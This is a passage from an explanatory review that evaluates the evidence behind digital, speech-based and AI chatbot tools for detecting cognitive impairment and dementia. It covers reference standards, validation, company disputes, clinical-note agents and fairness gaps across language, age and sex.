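Few people recover from cognitive impairment in two weeks, so the improvement on retesting is most likely the practice effect that Saint Louis University warns about. Only 58% of people were placed in the same SLUMS category both times, compared with 81% for Cognivue. Cognivue and the SLUMS put 54% of people in the same category, which is close to the 58% agreement between repeated SLUMS tests. A large part of the disagreement between the two tests may therefore come from the reference standard.

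The corrected labels also lower a figure that favoured Cognivue. The summary reports that 89% of people rated impaired in the first session were rated impaired again in the second, but the correct figure is 42 out of 63, or 67%.

Repeatable scores alone don't make Cognivue a better measure of thinking than SLUMS. Cognivue scores correlated more strongly than SLUMS scores with performance on a pegboard test of hand speed (0.60 against 0.51 when people used both hands) and with contrast vision (0.47 against 0.30). Hand speed and vision don't change much in two weeks, so a test that partly measures them will give repeatable results.

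### BioCog in Swedish primary care

A Swedish study used a stronger reference standard and a proper external validation. *Primary care detection of Alzheimer’s disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* (Tideman, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes BioCog, which patients take by themselves in about 11 minutes. They learn ten words, recall them straight away and again later, pick them out of a longer list, do a timed task that measures thinking speed, and answer questions about the date.

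The researchers built a statistical model from data on 223 patients in specialist care. It estimates the probability of impairment from four word-task scores, the speed-task result and the person's age. They fixed the model and its cut-off, then applied both to 403 people at 19 primary care centres who had sought help for cognitive symptoms. The reference standard was the Repeatable Battery for the Assessment of Neuropsychological Status (RBANS), a longer set of tests that neuropsychologists gave at a memory clinic.

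Accuracy was 89% in the specialist patients and 85% in primary care, and the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.93. A small drop of this kind is normal when a model meets new patients. In primary care, BioCog found 88% of impaired people and correctly cleared 82% of the others. The patients' own doctors, who had MMSE and MoCA results and a brain scan, were right 73% of the time. For 381 people who had taken every test, the results were:

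| Test | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCog | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| CANTAB (another digital test) | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| Mini-Cog (word recall and a clock) | 75% | 77% | 72% |
| MMSE | 71% | 64% | 80% |
| MoCA | 67% | 98% | 27% |

The other tests used published cut-offs, while BioCog's came from another group of Swedish patients, which gives it an advantage. Tideman and colleagues checked this by comparing the tests without cut-offs and adjusting for demographics, and BioCog still performed better. The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret. The doctors were deciding whether a patient had MCI or dementia, which involves daily life as well as test scores. The researchers judged their answers against a test battery, the RBANS, which should favor a test that resembles it.

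Tideman and colleagues also tried two cut-offs, with an undecided group between them. Accuracy rose to 90% among those classified, but 74 of the 403 people (18%) were left undecided, so about 73% of all 403 were classified correctly. This use of an undecided group is more defensible than Cognivue's because it excludes only people the tool left undecided, and a clinic could identify them and test them further.

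Only people whom a doctor already suspected of having a brain disease could join the study, and 57% of participants were impaired. With the same error rates in a group where 20% were impaired, about 55% of the people BioCog flagged would be impaired, compared with 87% in the study.

BioCog doesn't identify the cause of impairment either. It correctly flagged 82 of the 96 impaired people who did not have Alzheimer's disease. To identify Alzheimer's, the researchers simulated giving a blood test to the people BioCog flagged. Measured against biological evidence from spinal fluid or brain scans, this combination was 90% accurate, compared with 80% for the blood test alone and 70% for the doctors. Adding BioCog improved accuracy because some people have the biology of Alzheimer's without any impairment.

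### The dispute over Bio-Hermes

Bio-Hermes-001 seemed to offer doctors a way to tell which of two companies' competing tests is better. The study enrolled volunteers at 17 research sites in 2021 and 2022, and they took several digital tests and had blood tests and scans for amyloid.

One of the digital tests was Digital Clock and Recall, from the Boston company Linus Health. An iPad reads out three words, and the patient draws a clock from memory, copies another, and then tries to recall the words. According to Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026), in *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, the software extracts about 2,000 measurements, such as pen speed and pauses in speech. It gives a score out of 5, which it colours green, yellow or red.

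Linus Health's researchers compared their test, Digital Clock and Recall, with others on 930 Bio-Hermes participants. In *Concurrent detection of cognitive impairment and amyloid positivity* (Jannati, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), they argue that one short test can detect both impairment and amyloid. HIT Consultant (2025) reported an AUC for impairment of 0.83 for Digital Clock and Recall and 0.75 for Cognivue Clarity, a later version of Cognivue.

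Paul Estes of Cognivue replied in May 2026. Estes (2026), in *Clarifying comparative claims in digital cognitive assessment*, makes several objections:

- The Linus Health paper treated tests as equivalent if their AUCs were within 0.1 of each other, and Cognivue Clarity fell within that margin.
- The paper relied on old regulatory figures for Cognivue and cited none of Cognivue's three publications on the same volunteers.
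- It entered Cognivue Clarity into the comparison as its single most predictive variable plus the person's age, although Cognivue's overall scores already allow for age.
- It compared the test with blood markers that nobody had designed to detect cognitive impairment.

The strongest objection is about the margin. The two AUCs differ by 0.08, and Linus Health's test is described in a caption in the company's paper as only "marginally superior". The complaint about age is weaker, since a model can give little weight to an input that adds nothing. Estes has a better point in asking for a comparison of the overall scores that doctors see, because Linus Health chose how to represent its rival, and its own models can use far more than one variable.

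In *Concurrent Detection of Cognitive Impairment and Amyloid Positivity*, a preprint of the Linus Health work, blood markers had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.72 for detecting cognitive impairment. They did much better at detecting amyloid, their intended use.

Cognivue's evidence from the same volunteers is not very strong. Galvin, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) analysed 964 of them in *Detection of Amyloid Status and Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease Using Cognivue Clarity*. Estes quotes likelihood ratios from a related paper, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of impairment by 2.17 and a negative result multiplied them by 0.29. These imply a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 62%. In a group where 10% were impaired, about one in five positive results would be correct.

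A deeper problem affects both companies, and it comes from how the study sorted people into groups. *Analytical and clinical validation of a high accuracy fully automated digital immunoassay*, a paper about one of the blood tests, sets out the rules. Some participants joined the MCI or Alzheimer's group because they already had a diagnosis. Others joined on the basis of their scores:

| | MCI group | Mild Alzheimer's group |
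|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 24 to 30 | 20 to 24 |
| Delayed recall on a word list | Well below average for age | Well below average for age |
| Daily life | Still independent | Dependent on others |

The word list was the Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test (RAVLT), and "well below average" meant at least one standard deviation below. When a test has helped to define the groups, a measure of how well it separates them is biased in its favor. The Linus Health paper acknowledged this bias for the MMSE and the RAVLT. It reported that its test still beat the MMSE and that only the RAVLT did better.

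The rules clearly favoured the RAVLT, because people without a previous diagnosis had to do badly on it to enter either impaired group. They could have biased the comparison for or against the MMSE. Most healthy people also score 24 to 30, so the rules made it hard to distinguish MCI from normal ageing with the MMSE. This also weakens the claim in *Digital Clock and Recall is superior to the Mini-Mental State Examination*, which used 706 participants from the same study.

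Digital Clock and Recall was not used to sort participants into groups, according to *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies*, a 2026 paper on the same data, so the test was not judged against groups it had helped define. But the test ends by asking people to recall spoken words, and many participants were placed in the impaired groups because they recalled spoken words poorly. The comparison may therefore favour it over tests that measure memory in other ways. People whose planning or attention had declined but whose word memory had not could enter an impaired group only if they already had a diagnosis.

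Estes writes that head-to-head comparisons tend to favour whoever runs them, and this applies to Cognivue's too. An independent team could settle this by giving fixed versions of both tests to new people and comparing the results with a diagnosis made without the MMSE or the RAVLT. *Acceptable standards for clinic-based digital cognitive assessments* (2025), from the industry-linked Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, says that differences in performance and intended use have caused confusion about what such tests are good for.

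### Tests that people take by speaking

Several newer systems use a conversation instead of a tablet. SAMONG, a Thai test that runs on a website, is the closest to an ordinary memory test. People memorise three words, answer a question about orientation, name as many fruits as they can and then recall the three words. Software recognises the spoken answers and scores them out of 5.

*The Validation of a Web‐Based Self‐Administered Screening Tool for Dementia* (Samalapa, Ubonsutvanich and colleagues, 2025) compared the tool with geriatricians' diagnoses, which are a better reference standard than another short test. The geriatricians used the standard psychiatric manual and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a structured interview about memory and daily life. The tool had an AUC of 0.90, and at a cut-off of 2 points it identified 97% of people with dementia and correctly ruled it out in 72%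 of the others. The fruit-naming task alone performed almost as well, with an AUC of 0.88.

The conference abstract doesn't report how many people took part, or whether the researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients they tested it on. They tested everyone in a standardised setting, so the website's performance at home is unknown. The abstract gives no result for MCI. If 10% of users had dementia, about 28% of the people flagged would have it.

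Kuroda, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of artificial intelligence-based conversation voice analysis for detecting cognitive decline*, recorded 283 patients at a memory clinic in Tokyo and trained a classifier on 263 of them. The classifier uses only the sound of the voice, including pitch and silences, not the words. The researchers tested it on the other 20 patients, using one minute of each person talking about something fun they had done recently.

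The model classified 19 of the 20 speakers correctly, with an AUC of 0.99. The reference standard was the Mini-Mental State Examination, with a score of 23 or below counted as decline. Seven of the 12 speakers above that cutoff had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, so the model was marked correct for calling them normal. It may be good at telling dementia from milder problems, but the study provides no evidence that it can detect early decline.

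There were also only eight impaired speakers. The model identified seven, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 53% to 98%. Kuroda and colleagues suggest that people could use the model on a phone without special equipment, but they recorded everyone in a quiet room with an iPad and separated the patients' voices from the examiners' by hand in the test recordings. All the participants came from the memory clinic.

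### Chatbots that conduct the interview

Taking the patient's history is a large part of a dementia assessment. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent built to take this history before the patient sees a specialist. It ran on Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. The agent covered about 30 topics from a script written by specialists, and waited through 5 to 10 seconds of silence to avoid cutting off people who were trying to remember.

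The agent interviewed 30 patients at a memory clinic in the US, 18 of them with a relative or other companion. A specialist who hadn't seen the agent's interview then interviewed the patient on the same day or up to three months later. The researchers could compare the two interviews for 25 patients. The agent's interviews revealed 83.5% of the symptoms that patients had, and never indicated a symptom that the final judgement ruled out.

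These figures describe symptoms, not diagnoses. A neurologist and a trained colleague, rather than the agent, read both transcripts and decided whether each of 32 symptoms was present. When the two interviews conflicted, the raters used both to decide the right answer. The agent's interview therefore helped define the standard it was marked against, which makes a perfect specificity less surprising. The raters also excluded unclear answers from the calculation, 83 in the agent's transcripts and 73 in the specialists'.

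The study does show that the agent was thorough. Of the 21 symptoms that specialists thought every new patient should be asked about, the typical one went unmentioned in 13% of the agent's interviews and 30% of the specialists'. Some of the specialists' omissions were probably deliberate, because an experienced doctor skips questions that don't seem relevant. But companions contributed relatively less to the agent's interviews. Patients took about three turns for each one a companion took, compared with about one and a half in the specialists' interviews. Companions' accounts matter because people with memory loss often can't describe their own decline.

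Eleven of the 30 interviews ended early, seven of them because the agent mistook something the patient said for a request to stop. A person with memory problems might not notice that half the questions were missing. The researchers say the tool needs larger studies before deployment, and they have not tested whether it leads to better diagnoses.

DiAbot, a system from King Saud University in Saudi Arabia, has a much higher headline figure but much less evidence to support it. The CDR rates memory, orientation, judgement, community life, home life and personal care, and a published rule combines these ratings into an overall stage of dementia. In DiAbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o asks the questions and turns the answers into the six ratings. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules that anyone can inspect, then determines the stage.

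Alshamlan (2026) reports in *DiAbot* that a decision tree reached an accuracy of 99.86%. The tree received clinicians' ratings from 13,290 records in a large US research project and had to reproduce the overall stage. A fixed rule determines the stage from those ratings, so, as Alshamlan acknowledges, the result shows that the tree learned the rule. It does not show whether the chatbot can rate a patient.

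DiAbot's only test used 80 conversations that Alshamlan had written herself, playing patients at different stages. GPT-4o's ratings matched hers in 76 of them. No patient has used DiAbot in a published test, and nobody has measured the accuracy of the whole system from interview to final stage. DiAbot questions only the patient, whereas the real CDR also includes an interview with someone who knows the patient well. Alshamlan notes that patients under-report their problems more as they become more impaired.

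*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), a study from Kansas State University, has the weakest reference standard of all. The researchers recruited 170 Americans aged 55 and over through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and analysed the 153 who passed attention checks and had complete data. Participants typed answers to a chatbot's questions about work, family, hobbies and everyday difficulties. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify from these answers the 53 people who had said yes to the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?"

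Of the 18 combinations of model and method tested on the 31 people held back for testing, the most accurate used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and classified 23 people correctly (74%). Answering "no" for everyone would have been correct for 20. GPT-4o got 22 right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 21 when they read the whole interview without examples. Accuracy across the 18 combinations ranged from 48% to 74%, so the best result was probably partly luck. A model that used questionnaires, a short cognitive task and personality scores got 27 right, although some of those questionnaires ask about decline directly. Some of the chatbot's questions do too, so the language models' task was partly to find an answer that the person had already given.

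Believing that your memory is failing is also different from having a failing memory. Worried people with normal memories report problems, and people with dementia may not. Gautam and colleagues tried to predict other facts about the participants from their typed answers, and did best with neuroticism, the tendency to worry. Their best model explained 22% of the variation in neuroticism, compared with 6% for the one timed cognitive task. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants, but they fit the idea that the interviews reveal worry more than ability. Gautam and colleagues don't claim to detect MCI, and the participants didn't have a clinical examination that could show whether the chatbot would detect it.

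## Detection from doctor visits and medical notes

Passive detection looks for signs of cognitive decline in the sound of a check-up or the notes a doctor typed afterwards. Unlike a chatbot interview, it takes no extra time from the patient and involves no questions that reveal it is about memory. This suits a busy practice, but a man who came in about his knee can go home with a dementia flag on his record without knowing that software assessed his memory.

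Canary Speech (2026) sells a tool that returns results for MCI and Alzheimer's disease after 40 seconds of a patient's speech during a visit. The company instructs clinicians to get informed consent before recording. Its entry in a public registry of health AI products lists several data-security certifications but no accuracy figures.

### Recordings of primary care visits

The most direct test of the idea is *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* (Colonel, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. JAMA Neurology published the study in June 2026. The researchers recorded routine visits by 787 patients in New York and 179 in Chicago. The patients were 55 or older, spoke English and had no recorded diagnosis of MCI, dementia or a related disorder. Each wore a small microphone on the lapel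 or collar, then stayed for an interview after the appointment.

The reference test was the MoCA. The researchers counted patients as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below the average for their age and education, and 21% did.

To classify a patient, the software cuts the recording into 30-second segments. Whisper turns each segment into an embedding, a classifier estimates how likely it is that the segment comes from an impaired person, and the system combines the estimates into one probability per patient. The AUC was 0.733 in New York and 0.727 in Chicago, whose patients were not included in the training data. Hand-chosen features, such as pitch and pause length, did worse, with AUCs of about 0.6.

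An AUC of 0.73 is modest but credible. The MoCA cut-off already allows for age, so a model gains little from cues to the speaker's age. Muting the stretches where nobody spoke left the AUC almost unchanged, so the model was probably not relying on room noise. The doctor's voice is a harder problem, because Liu and colleagues could predict diagnoses from interviewers' speech in the Pitt recordings. When Colonel and colleagues isolated the patient's voice, the AUC was 0.729 in New York and 0.701 in Chicago, so the doctor's speech can explain only a small part of the result.

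The impairment label is a weaker part of the study. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the reference population will score at least one standard deviation below average, regardless of health. The study's 21% impairment rate isn't far above that, so some of the "impaired" patients were probably ordinary low scorers who hadn't declined. This could also have lowered the AUC, because the model would have had no decline to detect in them.

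News reports on the study mention pitch, speech timing and variability as the key predictors. Those predictors come from an analysis of a model that used hand-chosen features and had an AUC of about 0.6. The analysis doesn't show what the Whisper model, which performed better, uses.

### How useful a flag would be

In Chicago the system had a sensitivity of 68.2%, a specificity of 63.6% and a positive predictive value of 30.4%. These rates imply that about 34 of the 179 patients were impaired. The system would have flagged about 23 of them, along with 53 people who weren't impaired. A clinic that gave the MoCA only to flagged patients would test 42% of its patients and find about two thirds of the impaired patients. That is better than testing 42% at random, but the other third would appear to have been cleared.

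Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) reports the system's AUC of around 73% as its "overall accuracy". The error rates imply that the system was right about 64% of the time. The article also reports the researchers' estimate that the predictive value would drop to 16% in a clinic where 10% of patients were impaired, so five out of six people called back for a memory test would pass it.

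The system's behaviour also changed between the two cities:

| Version of the audio | Sensitivity, New York | Sensitivity, Chicago | Specificity, New York | Specificity, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82% | 52% | 52% | 73% |
| Stretches without speech muted | 83% | 68% | 44% | 64% |
| Patient's voice only | 84% | 49% | 51% | 74% |

The AUC was nearly the same in Chicago as in New York, so the model ranked patients about equally well in both cities. But it gave Chicago patients lower probabilities overall, so a fixed cut-off caught fewer impaired people there and raised fewer false alarms. A new clinic would have to reset the cut-off, which would require properly testing some of its own patients.

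The published sensitivity of 68.2% is the best of the three Chicago results and may partly reflect the choice of cut-off. Colonel and colleagues say they were aiming for a predictive value of about 30%. All three versions have a predictive value of exactly 30.4% in Chicago, while the values in New York range from 28% to 31%. Identical values would be a surprising coincidence if they had set the cut-offs on the New York data alone. The AUC is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

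Everyone in the study knew about the recording. The New York team reached 2,894 patients by phone, and 60% declined. People who suspect that their memory is failing may be more likely to refuse, in which case the study would have fewer cases than a clinic, or cases that are easier to detect.

### Reading the notes

Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, built a system that detects cognitive concerns in clinicians' notes. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, and npj Digital Medicine published the final one in January 2026. The data were 3,338 notes about 200 patients, written between 2016 and 2018. Reviewers judged whether each patient's chart contained cognitive concerns, and their judgments were the reference standard. The researchers used 100 patients to develop the system,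 half with concerns, and 100 to validate it, 33 with concerns.

CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), from the research group behind the study, describes the final design. The design has five agents, each a language model with its own instructions. They run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that a hospital can keep on its own computers. A Specialist agent reads a note and answers yes or no, with reasons. One agent then reviews the cases the Specialist missed, and another reviews its false alarms. Two more use their suggestions to revise the Specialist's instructions, and the cycle repeats.

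The agents work together to write the prompt, and they can only do this while they have the correct answers to compare with. The finished system is closer to one model following one prompt than to a panel of doctors discussing a patient.

The researchers value this approach partly because anyone can read the instruction. In the preprint, the agents' final version directs the model to look for dementia drugs, diagnoses, memory tests and reported changes, and to answer yes if any item on the list is met. The list also includes "preserved independence in functional abilities", so taken literally, a note that an old woman manages well on her own would count as a sign of decline. The model raised no false alarms with this instruction, so it evidently wasn't following it literally. Being able to read the instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that people can understand how the model reached its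 decision.

### The fall in sensitivity

The final system had a sensitivity of 91% on the development patients. On the validation patients, a group the researchers describe as closer to real-world conditions, its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity was 98%. CLAI attributes the drop in sensitivity to "prevalence shift", because 50% of the development patients had concerns, compared with 33% of the validation patients.

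Lower prevalence alone can't reduce sensitivity, because sensitivity counts only the people who have the condition. Suppose a tool finds 45 of 50 impaired people in a group of 100. Adding 50 unimpaired people lowers the prevalence to 33%, but the tool still finds 45 of the 50. For sensitivity to fall, something else has to change: the impaired patients, the fit between the system and its development data, or the labels. TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline* reports that the researchers expected lower sensitivity because the design is conservative. But the system was equally conservative with both groups.

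The preprint, which used the slightly older Llama 3 8B and had six agents, has enough detail to look for the cause:

| | Development patients | Validation patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average notes per patient | 22 | 11 |
| Plain question: sensitivity | 94% | 91% |
| Plain question: false-alarm rate | 80% | 44% |
| Neurologist-guided prompt: sensitivity | 87% | 70% |
| Agents' prompt: sensitivity | 84% | 61% |
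| Agents' prompt: patients left out as "uncertain" | 33 | 2 |

The "plain question" was simply whether the note indicated any cognitive concern.

**Case mix** is the mixture of obvious and subtle cases in a group. Here the records themselves also differed, with development patients having twice as many notes. The system in the preprint flagged a patient if it answered yes for any note, so a longer record gave it more chances. If each note about an impaired patient had the same independent chance of a yes, a tool that found 91% of patients from 22 notes would find only 70% from 11. This is a rough guide, because real notes aren't independent and the averages include unimpaired patients. The plain question's false alarms also fell sharply when the records were shorter, which fits this explanation. But its sensitivity hardly changed, so the number of notes can't be the whole explanation.

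The content of the notes probably affected the system's performance too. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports that it did well with full narratives but poorly when a concern appeared only as an entry in a problem list.

Tuning is the most likely cause of much of the fall. The agents rewrote their instruction by studying mistakes on 100 patients, and the 91% is their score on those same patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that the agents' F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while the score for prompts refined with experts' help fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Both approaches faced the same change in patients, so the agents' extra loss must come from their method, which fit the development notes more closely. Tian and colleagues list overfitting among the remaining challenges in the preprint.

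Excluding patients also raised the preprint's development score. The model sometimes gave unusable answers, including random strings of numbers, and the researchers excluded patients whose result was unclear. Six of the patients excluded in development had cognitive concerns. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity in development from 84% to 74%. The same correction lowers sensitivity in validation from 61% to 58%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 23 points to 16.

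Chance, the last possible explanation, could have made the fall in sensitivity look bigger or smaller but didn't cause it. The validation group had only 33 impaired patients, so a measured sensitivity of 62% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 45% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 91%.

### When the expert sided with the AI

Label quality is the explanation that has attracted the most attention. According to Mass General Brigham, an independent expert re-examined cases in which the system and the original reviewers disagreed, and supported the AI's reasoning in 58% of them. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the re-examination was blind, so the expert could not deliberately favour either side.

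Other accounts of the same study give a lower figure than 58%. HealthDay reports that the system was clinically correct in 7 of 16 cases (44%) that had counted as misses, and CLAI also gives 44%. The two percentages may describe different sets of cases, with the 58% including false alarms. They may also describe the same seven patients, because 7 is 58% of 12, and a sensitivity of 62% among 33 impaired patients implies 12 or 13 misses. Sixteen misses are too many for the validation group alone.

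Labeling errors can't fully explain the drop in sensitivity under either estimate. If 44% of the validation misses were really correct answers, sensitivity would rise from 62% to about 74%. If 58% were, it would rise to about 80%.

Even those figures are generous, because the expert looked only at disagreements. When the AI and the reviewers agreed, nobody checked whether both were wrong. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a tool's score but can hardly lower it, so a fair correction would also re-examine a sample of the agreements.

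In the 16 cases where the AI was judged right, it had not flagged the patient, and the expert agreed that the notes gave too little reason for concern. CLAI nevertheless writes that sometimes "the AI saw patterns that initial human review missed". Study co-author Hossein Estiri told Live Science that the AI often did not flag people whose notes didn't describe memory problems directly, even when a diagnosis of cognitive decline was listed elsewhere in the record.

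According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes*, the reviewers had the complete medical records, while the AI had only the notes. Its answer can therefore be a reasonable reading of the notes and still be wrong about the patient. If the system fails to flag a woman with dementia for this reason, it has still missed her diagnosis, even though its answer would be a success in research on how well language models read.

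### Which undiagnosed patients each study can find

The Mount Sinai study tested everyone with the MoCA, regardless of what their doctor had noticed, and excluded people who already had a diagnosis. Its impaired patients were therefore the people screening is meant to find, though the signal it found was weak. The study was a more demanding test than the one Pugh and colleagues ran on clinic recordings, where the impaired patients were people whose records already mentioned impairment.

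The Mass General Brigham figures are stronger, but they measure how well the AI agrees with people who reviewed the notes, not how well it detects cognitive decline. Notes contain only what a clinician noticed, or what a relative mentioned and the clinician wrote down. If the notes record no problem, the reviewers mark the patient as having no concerns, and the AI is scored as correct when it agrees. A patient with undetected dementia would therefore count towards the 98% specificity. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that families and carers often see the problem first, and that their observations seldom reach the record.

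Software that reads medical notes could find thousands of patients who show signs of impairment but have no diagnosis or dementia prescription, which no doctor has time to do. Massachusetts General Hospital points out that these signs often appear only in free text, because clinicians don't always make a formal diagnosis, refer the patient or prescribe anything. But the study doesn't report how many of the patients it flagged lacked a diagnosis, and in the preprint the agents are prompted to look for diagnoses and dementia drugs, which these patients don't have. Estiri told TechTarget that the system is "not a finished product", and it isn't in clinical use.

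A cognitive concern recorded in medical notes doesn't prove impairment. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* used GPT-4o and a smaller medical model to search for such concerns in the notes of older people whose later tests were normal. In that group, a system that flagged every mention of forgetfulness would read the notes correctly but send healthy people for tests.

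Some researchers use records to look further ahead. *CARE-AD* describes another multi-agent system, which searches notes for early signs of Alzheimer's. Its accuracy was 53% ten years before a diagnosis code appeared, which would be barely better than chance if equal numbers of patients did and did not go on to be diagnosed. The Passive Digital Marker is an algorithm that also works from health records. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and Owora, 2025) reports a randomised trial that paired it with a patient questionnaire.

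Both main studies used models that are now old. A newer model may well detect more from a patient's voice or follow instructions more faithfully, but it can't find signs in medical notes that nobody wrote down. The Mount Sinai patients would make a good test of how often signs go unrecorded, because they have medical records and MoCA scores, and about one in five was impaired without a diagnosis. Using a model to search the undiagnosed patients' charts would show how many of their doctors had already noted signs of impairment.

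## Differences by language, education, ethnicity, age and sex

Most of the accuracy figures in the sections above are averages over all participants. An average can hide a subgroup gap, which is a difference in a tool's error rates between groups, such as men and women or first- and second-language speakers. Researchers audit a tool for these gaps by calculating its error rates separately for each group.

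### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

A tool meets the standard of equal opportunity if it has the same sensitivity in every group. It meets the stricter standard of equalised odds if its false-alarm rate is the same in every group too.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people. English is a second language for 200 of them, and 10% of each language group are impaired.

| | First-language speakers | Second-language speakers | Everyone |
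|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired people | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Impaired people flagged | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| False alarms | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% | 89% |

The tool misses half of the impaired people among second-language speakers. Its overall accuracy is 89%, and its accuracy for second-language speakers is only four points lower than for other speakers. The missed cases barely affect accuracy because healthy people outnumber impaired people nine to one.

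If the tool finds 90% of impaired people in both groups but wrongly flags 40% of healthy second-language speakers, it meets the equal opportunity criterion but not equalised odds. Half of the first-language speakers it flags would be impaired, compared with one in five of the second-language speakers it flags.

A tool that satisfies equalised odds, meaning it has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, can still be right more often about the people it flags in one group than in another. If 20% of one group and 10% of another were impaired, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity in both would be right about 69% of the people it flagged in the first group and 50% in the second. When impairment is more common in one group, no tool that produces false positives can have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive value across the groups.

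A model can also have similar overall scores for two groups but tend to make different kinds of errors in each. The model in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, which uses health records, had similar overall scores for men and women. But it wrongly flagged 26% of men without dementia and 15% of women without it, and it missed slightly more of the women with dementia than of the men with it.

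### An audit of the PREPARE recordings

The broadest audit of speech classifiers is *The Voice of Equity*, in which researchers at Columbia University trained two models on 1,646 people from the PREPARE dataset and tested them on 412 others. One model, SpeechCARE, analyses sound and words separately and adjusts their relative weight for each person. The other is adapted from Whisper.

For each model, the researchers calculated the share of healthy people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's that it labelled correctly, then averaged the three shares. Guessing would score 33%. The table shows this average for each group, before and after the training changes that worked best for each model.

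| Group | SpeechCARE, before | SpeechCARE, after | Whisper, before | Whisper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 46% | 61% | 46% | 58% |
| Graduate degree | 46% | 62% | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 58% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Men | 57% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| English speakers | 57% | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| Spanish speakers | 45% | 43% | 48% | 54% |

Age initially made the biggest difference, with younger groups scoring around 77% to 83%. The models were especially bad at finding MCI in people over 80, identifying only 12% to 14% of cases. Adding altered or synthetic recordings of people over 80 to the training data raised this to only about 30%. Judging by these percentages, that age group may have included as few as 18 people with MCI, so the estimates are rough.

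Reweighting was the change that helped most. It makes mistakes on rare combinations of group and diagnosis count for more during training. The researchers reweighted by language for Whisper. For SpeechCARE, they reweighted by age and added recordings made with voice conversion software, which makes one person's speech sound like another person's.

As SpeechCARE improved, it became fairer by age but less fair by sex and language, as measured by equal opportunity. Men's and women's results started within half a point of each other, but women's ended nearly eight points higher. The gap between English and Spanish speakers grew from 12 points to 23. The wider gap by sex is hard to call a harm, since men's results also improved. The wider language gap is worse because Spanish speakers' results did not improve.

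Another method sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. It raised Whisper's score for people over 80 to 59% but lowered the youngest group's score to 68%. Replacing SpeechCARE's general text model with one trained only on Spanish raised the score for Spanish speakers to 53%, more than any other method did for that model. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model for retaining clues to a person's age, sex or language, left the main gaps almost unchanged.

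### False alarms among women and multilingual speakers

*Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026) audited a classifier that uses only sound. The study used recordings of 229 people from the Pitt corpus, 139 of them impaired, with the interviewer's voice and background noise removed. The table shows the share of unimpaired people whom the classifier correctly identified as unimpaired in three versions of the data.

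| Data | Men | Women | 65 and under | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 86% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Equal numbers impaired and unimpaired | 85% | 72% | 84% | 69% |
| Equal numbers of men and women too | 86% | 73% | 79% | 80% |

The 15-point age gap disappeared in the last version, but the gender gap was still 13 points. The paper's abstract describes younger people as at greater risk of misclassification because the classifier ranked them less accurately (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.83). But healthy older people had more false alarms in the first two versions.

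AUC also helps to show whether a gap can be fixed. If a classifier ranks men and women equally well, giving each group its own cut-off can equalise the error rates. Here the AUC was 0.82 for men and 0.77 for women, so separate cut-offs would not fully close the gap. But each test round on the last version included only about a dozen healthy women, so a 13-point gap amounts to one or two people per round. The evidence for an advantage for people with depression is even weaker, because only ten of the unimpaired people were depressed.

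Larger gaps appeared in tests of CognoMemory, an online assessment from the University of Sheffield in which a virtual agent asks 14 questions. In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers mainly on 974 people who spoke only English. They then tested them on 219 other healthy people who spoke only English and 202 healthy people who also spoke Somali, Chinese or South Asian languages such as Urdu and Punjabi. Everyone answered in English. The classifiers wrongly flagged 13% of the English-only speakers and 33% of the multilingual speakers, with rates from 28% to 37% across the multilingual communities. Among South Asian speakers in Sheffield, the false label was usually dementia, not MCI.

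If anything, the study design should have made the gap smaller. For each test, the researchers added people from the same community to the training data, all of them healthy, so the classifier could have learned to associate that community's way of speaking with being healthy.

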